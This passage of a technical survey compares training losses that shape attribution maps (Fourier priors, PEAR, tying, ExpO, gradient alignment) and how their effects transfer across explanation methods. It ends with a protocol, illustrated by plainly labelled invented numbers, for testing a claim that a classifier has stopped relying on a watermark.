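The clearest case of a plain-gradient penalty that also improved another method's maps comes from genomics. In *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) trained networks to predict from a DNA sequence where certain proteins bind. These proteins recognise short patterns, called motifs, of about 6 to 20 letters, so a good map should have high values over stretches of that length, and a map with many isolated spikes is probably noise.

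Their penalty takes the plain gradient map, smooths it slightly, and computes its Fourier transform, which splits the map into slow and fast waves. If m̂ᵢ is the share of the total strength at frequency i, the penalty is

1 − Σᵢ wᵢ · m̂ᵢ

The weight wᵢ is 1 for frequencies up to a cutoff set by the shortest plausible motif, and falls gradually above it. A map that contains only frequencies at or below the cutoff has a penalty of zero, regardless of the number or position of its motifs.

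Tseng and colleagues trained on gradients because they take little computation, and checked with DeepSHAP, which extends DeepLIFT to many baselines, in this case shuffled copies of each sequence. A smooth gradient map doesn't guarantee a smooth map from a method that uses baselines. Across four datasets and two types of network, the training made the DeepSHAP maps more concentrated and reduced their high-frequency content in every case.

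Smoothness alone wouldn't show that the maps had become more accurate, so the other checks are more informative:

| DeepSHAP maps | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution on planted motifs, artificial sequences | 0.218 | 0.659 |
| Share on binding sites from a separate experiment, three stem-cell proteins | 0.689 | 0.787 |
| Share on binding sites from a separate analysis, leukaemia cells | 0.236 | 0.298 |
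| Similarity between seeds, one blood-cell protein | 332.9 | 405.6 |

(The last three rows are for networks that predict a detailed binding profile. The similarity measure has no upper limit of 1.)

A comparison with weight decay, which penalises large weights, helps rule out the possibility that any regularisation would have had the same effect. For one protein, weight decay improved predictions more than the Fourier penalty did, but the DeepSHAP maps of the network trained with it matched the known binding regions less well (0.585) than those of networks trained with no penalty (0.595) or with the Fourier penalty (0.616).

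The gains weren't universal. In networks that only predict whether a sequence is active, the maps' precision on the leukaemia data fell slightly, from 0.235 to 0.229. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to secondary motifs outside the reference sites, which still help such a network predict activity correctly.

For the networks with yes-or-no predictions, accuracy rose a little on all four datasets (on one, for example, from 85.5% to 86.2%). This differs from the result for the constrained sentiment classifiers. The Fourier penalty excludes only biologically implausible patterns and doesn't restrict which positions the network can use, whereas the word marks may leave out something necessary for classification.

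Tseng and colleagues didn't train on DeepSHAP for comparison, so no transfer ratio is available for their study. They report only anecdotally that the plain gradient maps improved even more.

### From plain gradients to Expected Gradients

Almost nobody has trained on plain gradients and checked with EG, or the reverse, though both are among the most obvious choices for an explanation loss. The closest published test is in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Corrada Bravo and Feizi, 2021). The paper's method uses plain gradients to find the features that matter least, masks them, and penalises any resulting change in the output, rather than penalising the map itself. The paper's checks include Gradient SHAP, which estimates EG by sampling.

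They scored how precisely the maps picked out the informative part of the time series in six artificial datasets. The network was an LSTM with an added attention mechanism.

| Dataset | Plain gradient, before → after | IG, before → after | Gradient SHAP, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.014 → 0.046 | 0.233 → 0.252 | 0.244 → 0.261 |
| Small middle | 0.049 → 0.150 | 0.161 → 0.273 | 0.170 → 0.273 |
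| Moving middle | 0.044 → 0.082 | 0.262 → 0.251 | 0.276 → 0.256 |
| Moving small middle | 0.044 → 0.055 | 0.181 → 0.201 | 0.187 → 0.200 |
| Rare time | 0.186 → 0.278 | 0.271 → 0.378 | 0.279 → 0.373 |
| Moving rare time | 0.144 → 0.276 | 0.233 → 0.388 | 0.238 → 0.381 |

The average gain was 0.068 under plain gradients and 0.058 under Gradient SHAP, so most of the benefit carried over. But on one dataset, the plain gradient maps improved while the IG and Gradient SHAP maps got worse. A developer who checked only the method used in training would have missed this. Because the training rewards stable outputs under masking, the result may not apply to a direct penalty on gradients.

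The DeepSHAP result on DNA is a second near match, since DeepSHAP also averages over baselines. No published study seems to run the reverse test, with EG in the loss and plain gradients as the check. Erion and colleagues describe their framework as "agnostic to the particular attribution method", but this refers to which attribution method is used in training, not to whether the training also affects the maps of other methods.

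### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has left this gap open and moved further from gradients. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to training on Grad-CAM because two heatmaps can agree even when the model's decision depends on different evidence. They fine-tune image models using a search that adds image regions one at a time and records how the output changes. When an image is flipped, the search should then select the corresponding regions in the same order.

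On a vision transformer, this nearly doubled the stability of the maps, from 0.14 to 0.27, and lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. The maps' improvement in locating objects was largest with the search method and carried over only partly to a gradient-based method. Accuracy on transformed images, which doesn't depend on any attribution method, rose by 0.55 points on a ResNet-50 and 0.33 on another convolutional network. These gains are small compared with the change in the maps.

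For language models, the closest recent study concerns explanations that the models write themselves. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on one style of explanation, such as a copy of the text with the decisive words blacked out, and tested them on other styles, such as a rewritten text that should change the answer. The share of faithful explanations also rose in styles the models had not trained on. This is encouraging for transfer between forms of explanation, but training could improve written explanations without changing attribution maps, because the maps are calculated from the model's internals rather than written by the model.

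The study by Ferreira and colleagues is still the most detailed test that uses attribution maps on text. It covers one task and one pretrained encoder, which is far smaller than current language models. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat it on a large generative model, so nobody knows whether training on rollout or gradient × input would carry over to other methods, or lower accuracy, to a similar degree in such a model.

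## Training a model so that the methods agree

A developer can also reward agreement between methods directly, instead of penalising one method's maps and hoping that the effect transfers. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues tried this in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* with a loss called PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization). It rewards correlation between a model's plain gradient and IG maps, without specifying which features the model should use.

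### The agreement loss

If a is the plain gradient map for an input and b is the IG map, the loss is

total loss = (1 − λ) · task loss − λ · [ μ · s(a, b) + (1 − μ) · p(a, b) ]

Here p is the Pearson correlation and s is the Spearman correlation. The weight λ sets the importance of agreement relative to accuracy, and μ divides the agreement term between the two correlations. In most experiments μ was 0.75.

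The paper prints a plus sign in front of the agreement term, but it should be a minus sign, as shown here. Training lowers the loss, so a plus sign would push the maps apart. The printed correlation formulas also need correcting, because they subtract the mean from the scores in the numerator but not in the denominator. As printed, they would give two identical maps (1, 2, 3) a correlation of 0.14 instead of 1.

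Pearson correlation compares the signed scores, while this version of Spearman ranks the absolute scores and so ignores signs. In one of the paper's examples, two maps have identical absolute scores but different signs, so their Spearman correlation is 1 and their Pearson correlation is −0.83. Ranks change in jumps, so their derivative is zero almost everywhere and training can't use them. Schwarzschild and colleagues replace them with soft ranks, which change gradually as one score approaches another.

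Both methods in the loss must be differentiable, which rules out LIME. The researchers chose plain gradients and IG because they expected agreement between these two to make the model more linear. If the gradient at the input has to match the average gradient along a path to it, the simplest solution is a constant gradient along that path.

### Results on three tables

The experiments used three datasets with two classes each: Bank Marketing (six features), California Housing (seven) and Electricity (seven). The networks had three hidden layers of 100 units. The main comparison is between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5.

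On California Housing, the pairwise rank agreement between plain gradients and IG on test data rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was in the loss, rose from 56% to 79% (chance is 50%). Agreement also improved on the other datasets and under the other measures that Krishna and colleagues proposed. However, the networks with λ = 0.5 trained for 50 epochs and those with λ = 0 for only 30, so longer training may account for some of the change.

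The cost in accuracy varied. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with μ = 0.75 for the PEAR networks:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

At λ = 0.5, PEAR lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on Bank Marketing, 1.7 on California Housing and 1.2 on Electricity. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider a loss acceptable if the network still beats logistic regression, since a user could otherwise choose the simpler model. By that standard, California Housing is the weakest case, because PEAR removed half of the network's advantage over logistic regression there. With the Pearson term alone (μ = 0) and λ = 0.5, accuracy on that dataset fell to 80.3%, below that of logistic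 regression.

### Adding meaningless features

Two methods could also agree because both have stopped giving useful information. To test for this, the researchers doubled the number of features by adding random ones, retrained the networks, and counted how often at least one random feature appeared in a map's top five. The table gives these percentages without PEAR and with it (λ = 0.5). For random maps, the figure would be over 98%.

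| Method | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.4 → 25.1 | 22.6 → 21.2 | 11.8 → 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1 → 12.0 | 8.7 → 20.4 | 16.0 → 9.5 |
| Plain gradient | 1.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
| Gradient × input | 43.2 → 34.9 | 24.8 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 8.6 |
| IG | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 6.8 → 3.1 |

No method got worse on Bank Marketing or Electricity, but five of the six got worse on California Housing, where the figure for SHAP more than doubled. The maps didn't become noise, but the test can't show whether they rank the real features correctly.

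Agreement between methods is some evidence that a map is accurate when the methods could easily have disagreed, but it is much weaker evidence after training with PEAR, which rewards agreement.

### Does their IG include the distance from the baseline?

The argument about linearity works only if IG leaves out the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. For the linear model 3x₁ + x₂ at (0.2, 2), the plain gradient is (3, 1), and full IG from a zero baseline is (0.6, 2). These maps rank the features in opposite order, and their Pearson correlation is −1. With the factor included, PEAR would give this linear model the worst possible agreement score, and training would push the weights away from the values that fit the data.

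Schwarzschild and colleagues cite the original definition of IG by Sundararajan and colleagues, which includes the factor, but describe IG as the average gradient along a path, without the factor. Their results with random features suggest that they left it out. A random feature with a small gradient can still get a high score if the method multiplies that gradient by a large input value, and gradient × input often ranked random features highly. Full IG should have the same weakness, but in their results IG almost never ranked random features highly, much like the plain gradient. This evidence is indirect, so anyone who trains with the researchers' package, *pear xai*, should check the setting first.

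A developer who wants the factor can include it in both maps by pairing full IG with gradient × (input − baseline). These two are equal on a linear model, so the argument about linearity still applies.

### Weight decay and the linearity test

To measure linearity, Schwarzschild and colleagues drew a plane through three random test points, fitted a linear function to the network's logit on that plane, and recorded the mean absolute error. They did this for ten planes. They expected the error to fall as λ rose, and on Electricity it did.

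They then trained networks without PEAR but with increasing weight decay. The linear-fit error fell by a similar amount, but agreement between the methods hardly improved. They conclude that linearity alone isn't enough for agreement. That can't be true of an exactly linear model, where the gradient equals its average along any path. So the linearity they measured must differ from the kind that makes maps agree. The theory suggests several possible differences, but nobody seems to have tested them.

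Weight decay may have lowered the linear-fit error simply by shrinking the logits. Halving a network's output halves the error, but it also halves every score in both maps, so no correlation or ranking changes. In a ReLU network with four layers of weights and no biases, shrinking every weight by 10% lowers both the output and the error by 34%. Dividing the error by the spread of the logits on each plane would show how much of the improvement isn't due to shrinkage. At the strongest setting, weight decay must have done more than rescale the logits, because accuracy on Electricity fell from 81.3% to 76.9%, and rescaling doesn't change which class has the highest logit.

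Another possibility is that the test measured linearity in the wrong places. IG depends on the line from the baseline to the input, but the test used planes through three data points. For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) bends along the diagonal, so a linear function fits it badly on a plane that crosses the diagonal. But its gradient is constant on any line from zero to a point off the diagonal, so the plain gradient equals the average gradient there. A network can therefore become closer to linear between data points without becoming closer to linear along IG's paths, or the reverse. Fitting the linear function along those paths would settle this.

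The error also measures the function's values rather than its slopes. Small, rapid ripples in the function hardly affect a linear fit but can change the gradient a lot, and weight decay may not have removed them.

PEAR may have worked partly by spreading out the features' scores. If the gradient is (1.0, 0.9) and the average gradient is (0.9, 1.0), each score differs by only 0.1, but the two methods rank the features in opposite orders. If they are (2.0, 0.2) and (1.8, 0.4), each score differs by 0.2, but the ranking is the same because the gap between the features is wider. Unlike weight decay, PEAR rewards such gaps. Comparing the gaps in the two sets of networks would test this explanation.

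### Text classifiers that keep words apart

Training can also raise agreement without putting any map in the loss. In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) suspected that methods disagree on text because a network's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each word, become too similar. Each vector then describes the whole sentence more than its own word, which makes it hard to tell how important individual words are.

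They tried two existing penalties on this. With hₜ as the hidden state at word t, eₜ as the word's embedding, h̄ as the average hidden state and T as the number of words, the penalties are

conicity = (1/T) · Σₜ cos(hₜ, h̄)

tying = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

Lowering conicity spreads the hidden states in different directions. Tying keeps each hidden state close to the embedding of its own word. Neither requires second derivatives, so both take less computation than PEAR.

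Jukić and colleagues trained an LSTM with attention and the small transformer DistilBERT on four text datasets, with five seeds each. They compared DeepLIFT, IG, DeepSHAP and Gradient SHAP, but not plain gradients. The table gives the average Pearson correlation over all pairs of methods.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary | Conicity | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, subjectivity | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
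| LSTM, film review sentences | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| LSTM, question types | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| LSTM, full film reviews | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| DistilBERT, subjectivity | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| DistilBERT, film review sentences | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT, question types | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| DistilBERT, full film reviews | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Tying raised agreement in all eight cases, and did so under Kendall's coefficient too. Conicity raised it less reliably. Neither penalty lowered the F1 score by more than 0.03, partly because the researchers picked the strongest penalty that stayed within three points of the ordinary model on validation data. The LSTM averages overstate agreement because DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP gave perfectly correlated maps on the ordinary LSTM. Without that pair, the ordinary LSTM's average on the subjectivity data falls from 0.66 to 0.59.

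Tying may reduce interactions between words. This would fit the theory, because all path methods with the same baseline agree in a model without interactions. The paper doesn't measure interactions, so this explanation is also a conjecture.

Jukić and colleagues also argue for Pearson over Kendall. In their example, two methods both give "great" by far the highest score in a seven-word sentence, but rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders. Kendall's coefficient is −0.43 and Pearson's is 0.99. Pearson fits better if users care only about the few words that stand out. But one dominant word can also keep Pearson high when the methods disagree about the second and third most important words, so it is safer to report both coefficients. A measure isn't better because it shows more agreement, so Pearson's higher values throughout their experiments are not a reason to prefer it.

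They found, surprisingly, that the maps agreed less on easy examples, which the model classified correctly after every one of five training epochs, than on ambiguous ones, which it got right two or three times. On the subjectivity data, the average correlation was 0.28 for easy examples and 0.48 for ambiguous ones. With tying, the figures were 0.52 and 0.74. In the ordinary models, confident predictions tended to have small gradients. In flat regions, a small Lipschitz constant limits the absolute difference between IG and the gradient, but the maps can still correlate poorly because correlations depend on the difference relative to the size of the scores. For example, maps of (0.01, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.01) are very close but rank the features in opposite order.

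### Losses that steady the gradient

Several other losses make a model smoother or closer to linear around each input. These losses should help the methods agree, but the papers that introduced them report other measurements, not agreement.

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) proposed ExpO in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*. For each training input, ExpO samples nearby points, fits a linear function to the model's outputs there, and adds the squared error of that fit to the loss. On seven regression datasets, training with ExpO usually reduced the error of LIME's explanations by at least a quarter, for example from 0.14 to 0.057 on housing prices. Explanations from MAPLE, which learns its neighbourhoods from the data, also fitted better in most cases. Prediction error stayed about the same or fell.

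Plumb and colleagues did not compare LIME's map with MAPLE's, or either with a gradient map. If one linear function fits the model well throughout a neighbourhood, methods that use only points in that neighbourhood should give similar weights. IG may use points much further away. On Plumb and colleagues' standardised data, the average input, which can serve as IG's baseline, lies about twice as far from a typical point as ExpO's samples do.

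The ExpO study tested its explanations on people, which nobody seems to have done for PEAR. The 54 participants whose results counted had to raise a predicted house price by changing one feature at a time. They needed 8.0 steps on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one. So explanations can become more useful without any evidence that different methods agree.

Plumb and colleagues also found that ordinary penalties on the weights barely changed the quality of explanations, including the linear-fit error, but in the PEAR experiment weight decay did lower that error. The shrinking explanation could account for the difference, because a classifier can shrink its logits and keep the same labels, while a regression network has to match its targets and would predict worse if it shrank its outputs. The difference would also make sense if Plumb and colleagues used weaker penalties.

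Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, wanted IG maps that an attacker can't alter with invisible changes to an image. During training, their program searches near each input x for a point x′ that makes the following term large:

λ · Σᵢ | IGᵢ(x, x′) |

Here, IG attributes the change in training loss from x to x′ to the input features. Without the absolute values, completeness would reduce the sum to loss(x′) − loss(x). Adding this to loss(x) with λ = 1 would give loss(x′), the objective of ordinary adversarial training. The absolute values stop positive and negative scores from cancelling. Approximating IG with a single gradient at x turns the method into a penalty on input gradients.

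On flower photographs, only 8% of the 1,000 pixels that IG ranked highest for the ordinary network stayed in the top 1,000 after an attack. With this penalty, 65% stayed, compared with 56% after adversarial training alone. The penalty lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 85.3%. The pixel percentages compare IG maps before and after an attack, so they measure stability rather than agreement between methods.

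Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, show why steadiness needs careful measurement. A common penalty is the distance between the gradients at x and at a slightly perturbed copy of x. A ReLU network can lower this distance by scaling down its weights, which shortens both gradients but leaves their directions, and so the maps' patterns, unchanged. The PEAR experiment with weight decay may have run into the same problem. Joo and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the angle between the two gradients:

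½ · (1 − cos(∇f(x + δ), ∇f(x)))

Here δ is the perturbation. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured the cosine similarity between maps with and without noise in the image:

| Training | Plain gradient | Gradient × input | LRP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.724 | 0.708 | 0.972 | 94.0% |
| Distance penalty | 0.908 | 0.898 | 0.988 | 93.3% |
| Distance and angle | 0.931 | 0.924 | 0.989 | 93.0% |

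The loss contained only plain gradients, so the stability transferred to the other methods. Training took about four times as long as usual.

Although they didn't compare methods with each other, their angle penalty is directly relevant to whether methods agree. If every gradient in a region lies within some angle below 90° of the gradient at x, so does the average of those gradients. In a small ball around x, that average is the SmoothGrad map. Along the line from the baseline to x, it is IG without the multiplication by the difference between x and the baseline. Applying the angle penalty along that whole line would therefore make the plain gradient and this form of IG agree more closely in direction, but no one seems to have published an experiment that tries it.

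When Joo and colleagues gave the angle penalty too much weight, the maps highlighted edges in every image. The maps were very stable but no longer showed which pixels mattered to the prediction. A loss that rewards agreement between methods could have the same effect, so developers need a separate test of whether the maps are still informative.

### Recent work reconciles the maps after training

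No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have developed PEAR's approach further. Recent work on disagreement mostly leaves the model unchanged. *WISCA* (2025), for example, combines the scores of several methods into one consensus map, and gives less weight to predictions that are uncertain or far from the true value. But if one method measures a rate and another measures a share of the output, their average doesn't measure either one.

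*GRANITE* (2026) divides the inputs into regions where features interact less or their distributions matter less, so that the methods' explanations agree better within each region. For f = x₁ · x₂ with x₂ equal to either 0 or 1, splitting on x₂ gives f = 0 in one region and f = x₁ in the other. The features don't interact in either region, which removes the cause of many disagreements. The drawback is that the user gets a separate explanation for each region.

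*Local Additive Feature Attribution* questions whether all disagreement between methods needs fixing. It treats disagreement as informative only when the methods share the same output, baseline, path and way of perturbing inputs. Plain gradients and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so a difference between them isn't a fault. Training a model so that such methods agree changes the model until the two quantities happen to match. This restricts the model without correcting the methods, though it may be worth doing if many people will explain the model with different tools.

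### Agreement by training or by construction

Removing the biases from a ReLU network achieves part of PEAR's aim without an extra loss, because the plain gradient then equals the average gradient along the line from zero to the input. If PEAR uses a zero baseline and leaves out the distance factor, its agreement term is at its best possible value before training begins. Such a network can still be far from linear (it can compute max(x₁, x₂), for example), so PEAR's loss doesn't by itself require a linear model.

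The guarantee holds for every input, including ones unlike the training data, whereas PEAR reached 96% pairwise agreement on test data from the same source as its training data. Removing the biases also saves computation, while PEAR has to calculate IG maps and differentiate through them at every training step. The accuracy losses look similar, at 0.2 to 1.4 points for Hesse and colleagues' image networks and 0.1 to 1.7 for PEAR at λ = 0.5, but the tasks and accuracy measures differ too much for a fair comparison.

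PEAR applies more widely than removing the biases, because it works with baselines other than zero and with any architecture whose maps the program can differentiate. It also raised agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME. Removing the biases guarantees nothing about those two methods, because they examine points around the input rather than on the line to zero. No published study seems to have trained a bias-free network and a PEAR-trained one on the same data and compared all the methods. Until someone does, a bias-free network is the better choice when zero is a sensible baseline and the user needs only gradient-based maps measured from it. PEAR is worth trying on small tabular models when the user also needs LIME or SmoothGrad to agree.

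## Testing a claim that the choice of method no longer matters

A developer who has trained an image classifier to ignore a watermark may claim that users can now explain the classifier with any attribution method. A reviewer can check this in five steps: state the claim precisely, choose methods that could prove it wrong, compare the network with others that had no such training, repeat the comparison on different data, and alter the watermark to see whether the predictions change.

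### Writing the claim down

The developer should say whether the claim is that the methods give the same map, the same ranking or the same verdict, and which methods, baselines, inputs and output it covers. A testable claim might be that the watermark gets less than 10% of the total absolute attribution for the predicted class's logit, on X-rays from three named hospitals, under five named methods. The reviewer should set the limit and choose the measure before seeing any maps.

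A claim about "any attribution method" is too broad if the network responds to the watermark at all. If the baseline for integrated gradients (IG) is the same image without its watermark, the watermark's pixels get 100% of the attribution because no other pixels differ, even if removing the watermark changes the logit by only 0.001. The watermark's share can also fall because scores elsewhere have grown, so the reviewer should also record its total score in units of the network's output.

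### Choosing methods that could prove it wrong

The best methods for checking a network depend on how it was trained. If the explanation loss used plain gradients, the main risk is that the network has become flat at the training inputs but still depends on the watermark. IG or expected gradients (EG) can detect this. If the loss used EG, plain gradients are a good check, because a small, rapid ripple in the function could make them large while leaving the EG score near zero. Changing the baseline helps detect reliance on features that equal the old baseline, such as a black mark when the baseline is black. At least one check should use a method that doesn't need gradients, such as occlusion.

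Including methods that are nearly identical adds little to the test. For example, Gradient SHAP is a sampled version of EG, and ε-LRP equals gradient × input on a ReLU network. Running all the methods on an ordinary network first will show which ones already agree.

A checking method is also useless if its maps carry no information about the network in question. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) studied tests that use retraining to check for this information in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. The best known, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every image and trains a new network on what is left. If the method found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. Cai and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and deleting the rest. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits after each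 test deleted 90% of the pixels.

| Pixels ranked by | Highest deleted (lower is better) | Highest kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Plain gradient | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| IG | 97.0% | 99.0% |

IG is the worst method in one column and the best in the other, although the maps are the same. Cai and colleagues explain this by the signs of the scores. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels leaves the most negative ones, which also carry information about the class. In one of their examples, the negative pixels of a 7 form a 1, and a new network can learn that pattern. Ranking pixels by absolute score or keeping the highest-scoring pixels avoids this problem.

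Retraining a large network many times takes too much computation, so they also tried keeping the top pixels and retraining only the last layer, on a tenth of the data. This was about 100 times faster. They used it to test EG and other methods on two ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-T. With 10% of the pixels kept, accuracy was:

| Pixels ranked by | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
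|---|---|---|
| Random order | 13.0% | 8.0% |
| Plain gradient | 13.1% | 7.4% |
| Gradient × input | 15.6% | 9.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 18.1% | 27.3% |
| IG | 24.7% | 9.9% |
| EG | 22.1% | 19.4% |

On Swin-T, IG did barely better than random, so a low IG score for a watermark would mean little. Cai and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they didn't test. IG's straight path may run through a long flat stretch, or interactions between pixels may cancel out along it, as they do for (x₁ − x₂)² on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

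A reviewer can run this test, which takes less compute, on the network under review and drop any checking method that does no better than random. However, the deleted pixels take the value of IG's baseline, which may favour IG. Cai and colleagues also treat IG's top ranking as evidence that the test works, because theory led them to expect it. This reasoning is circular if the aim is to find out whether IG works. None of their networks was trained with an explanation loss, so the study evaluates attribution methods, not claims of invariance.

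### Comparison networks

The reviewer needs several networks trained with the explanation loss and several trained without it, with only the random seed differing within each group. Five of each is a reasonable minimum. A drop in the watermark's share means little if it is no larger than the usual difference between seeds.

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two equally good networks rank two correlated features in opposite orders, a fixed ranking must either tie those features or be wrong for at least one network. A claim that a training procedure always produces the same ranking should therefore allow such ties.

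It also helps to have a control network that saw watermarks during training but couldn't learn anything from them, as Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the data, and on half of each in another. They trained five networks on each of five random splits of the data and measured accuracy by AUC.

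The networks that could use the watermark did so, and their AUC fell from 0.923 on data similar to their training data to 0.790 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. The control networks scored between 0.886 and 0.892 on every version of the test data. Yet in both groups, all five attribution methods, including IG and Gradient SHAP, gave the watermarked area about twice as much attribution per pixel as the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 61 to 70% of the variation in this ratio, while the type of training explained 2 or 3%.

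Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect what stands out in an image. Part of the effect probably comes from multiplying by the input, since the watermark made pixels brighter. When they reversed the colour scale so that bright pixels had low values, IG and Gradient SHAP gave the watermark less attribution in both groups instead of more. They didn't test plain gradients. The difference between the two groups was small but always in the right direction. A reviewer can therefore learn something by comparing a network with a control, but very little from the network's share alone.

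The ordinary networks also have to rely on the watermark, or the training has no reliance to remove. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes how to ensure this by reassigning some labels so that the original image content predicts them less well, then adding a watermark that matches the new labels. A network can then reach high accuracy only by using the watermark. For text, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends a similar protocol by Bastings and colleagues, who plant known shortcut words, confirm that the model uses them, and check whether each method ranks them near the top.

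### Shifted data and a direct test

An explanation loss acts only on the training data, so the methods' maps may no longer agree on other data. The reviewer should repeat the comparison on images from a new source, and on images where the watermark differs in brightness, size or position.

The last step tests the network directly. The reviewer pastes the watermark onto images that don't have one and compares the network's output with and without it. This is better than erasing existing watermarks, which can leave traces that also affect the output. The reviewer should record the change in the logit difference as well as the change in accuracy, because the logit difference can change a lot without changing the predicted class. By completeness, the change in output equals the total IG score when the baseline is the same image without the watermark.

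### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A network classifies X-rays as healthy or showing pneumonia. In the training data, a white hospital watermark appears on most of the pneumonia images and few of the healthy ones. It covers 4% of the image. Two developers penalise plain gradients on the watermark. Developer A also fades the watermark to random strengths during training, so the penalty applies at every strength. Developer B uses the images as they are.

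The table gives the percentage of the absolute attribution that falls on the watermark, as a mean and standard deviation over five seeds. The control networks trained on data in which the watermark was equally common in both classes. In the last row, the watermark has moved from the pneumonia images to the healthy ones.

| Invented results | Ordinary | Control | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
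| Plain gradient (training method) | 30 ± 4 | 4 ± 1 | 1 ± 1 | 1 ± 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 29 ± 4 | 4 ± 1 | 2 ± 1 | 8 ± 3 |
| IG, black baseline | 38 ± 5 | 8 ± 2 | 7 ± 1 | 33 ± 6 |
| EG | 35 ± 5 | 7 ± 2 | 6 ± 1 | 31 ± 6 |
| Occlusion | 41 ± 6 | 5 ± 2 | 4 ± 2 | 37 ± 7 |
| Accuracy, usual watermarks | 95% | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| Change when the watermark moves (points) | −34 ± 5 | 0 ± 1 | −1 ± 1 | −31 ± 6 |

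Developer A's results support a same-verdict claim with a limit of 10%. All five averages are below the limit, though the reviewer should also check each network separately. The IG share of 7% is higher than the watermark's 4% of the area, but the control networks have a similar share, so the difference is not evidence of remaining reliance on the watermark. Moving the watermark hardly affects accuracy. The three points of accuracy lost on the usual images are what the watermark had contributed, since the control networks also reach 92%.

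Developer B's results refute the claim, even though the training method's own maps look perfect. The IG share fell by only 5 points (standard error about 3.5, with five seeds per group), and accuracy still drops by 31 points when the watermark moves. The watermark was always either fully present or absent in B's data, so the networks' output could become flat at both values and still rise steeply between them. Plain gradients measure the slope only at those two values, so they miss the rise, which IG picks up along its path from a black image.

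Two other patterns are possible. If all five shares are low but accuracy falls when the watermark moves, the methods agree but the network still relies on the watermark. This can happen if training adds the same function to every logit, which changes the maps but not the predictions. If one method gives a high share but the direct test shows no effect, the choice of method still matters, although the network may be fit for use.

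### Why agreement isn't correctness

Several methods can make the same mistake. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made images from two blocks, a handwritten 0 or 1 and a square pattern that was the same for both classes. The digit was placed randomly at the top or bottom. Their networks classified 99.99% of the images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of the predictions. But plain gradients, IG, SmoothGrad, LRP, Guided Backpropagation and even occlusion all highlighted the pattern as well as the digit.

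Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. In other images the digit appears where the pattern is in this one, so the network is sensitive to digit-like changes there. The gradient map measures that sensitivity correctly, but it will mislead anyone who reads it as a map of what the network used in this image.

When the digit was always at the top, the leakage disappeared, and nearly all the methods highlighted only the digit. But when the digit moved to the bottom, those networks were only about 55% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The protocol includes shifted data because this failure could not be seen in the maps, which had looked sensible and agreed with each other.

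Shah and colleagues trained new networks on real photographs, keeping either the pixels with the largest gradients or those with the smallest. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels. But the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful for a simple network on photographs of house numbers, and for adversarially trained networks. The test assumes that a retrained network uses the same features as the original. The signs of the scores may also matter. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by absolute gradient, whereas Cai and colleagues kept the top 10% by signed gradient on CIFAR-10 and got 72.6% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for random pixels.

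Agreement among IG, EG and SHAP has a further weakness, because completeness can produce it automatically. In a model with one feature, every complete method must give that feature the whole difference between the output at the input and the (average) output at the baseline, so the methods agree whatever the function does near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the same for models with many features. They construct models that pair any chosen score with any chosen response near the input, and IG, EG and SHAP all give that score if they share a baseline.

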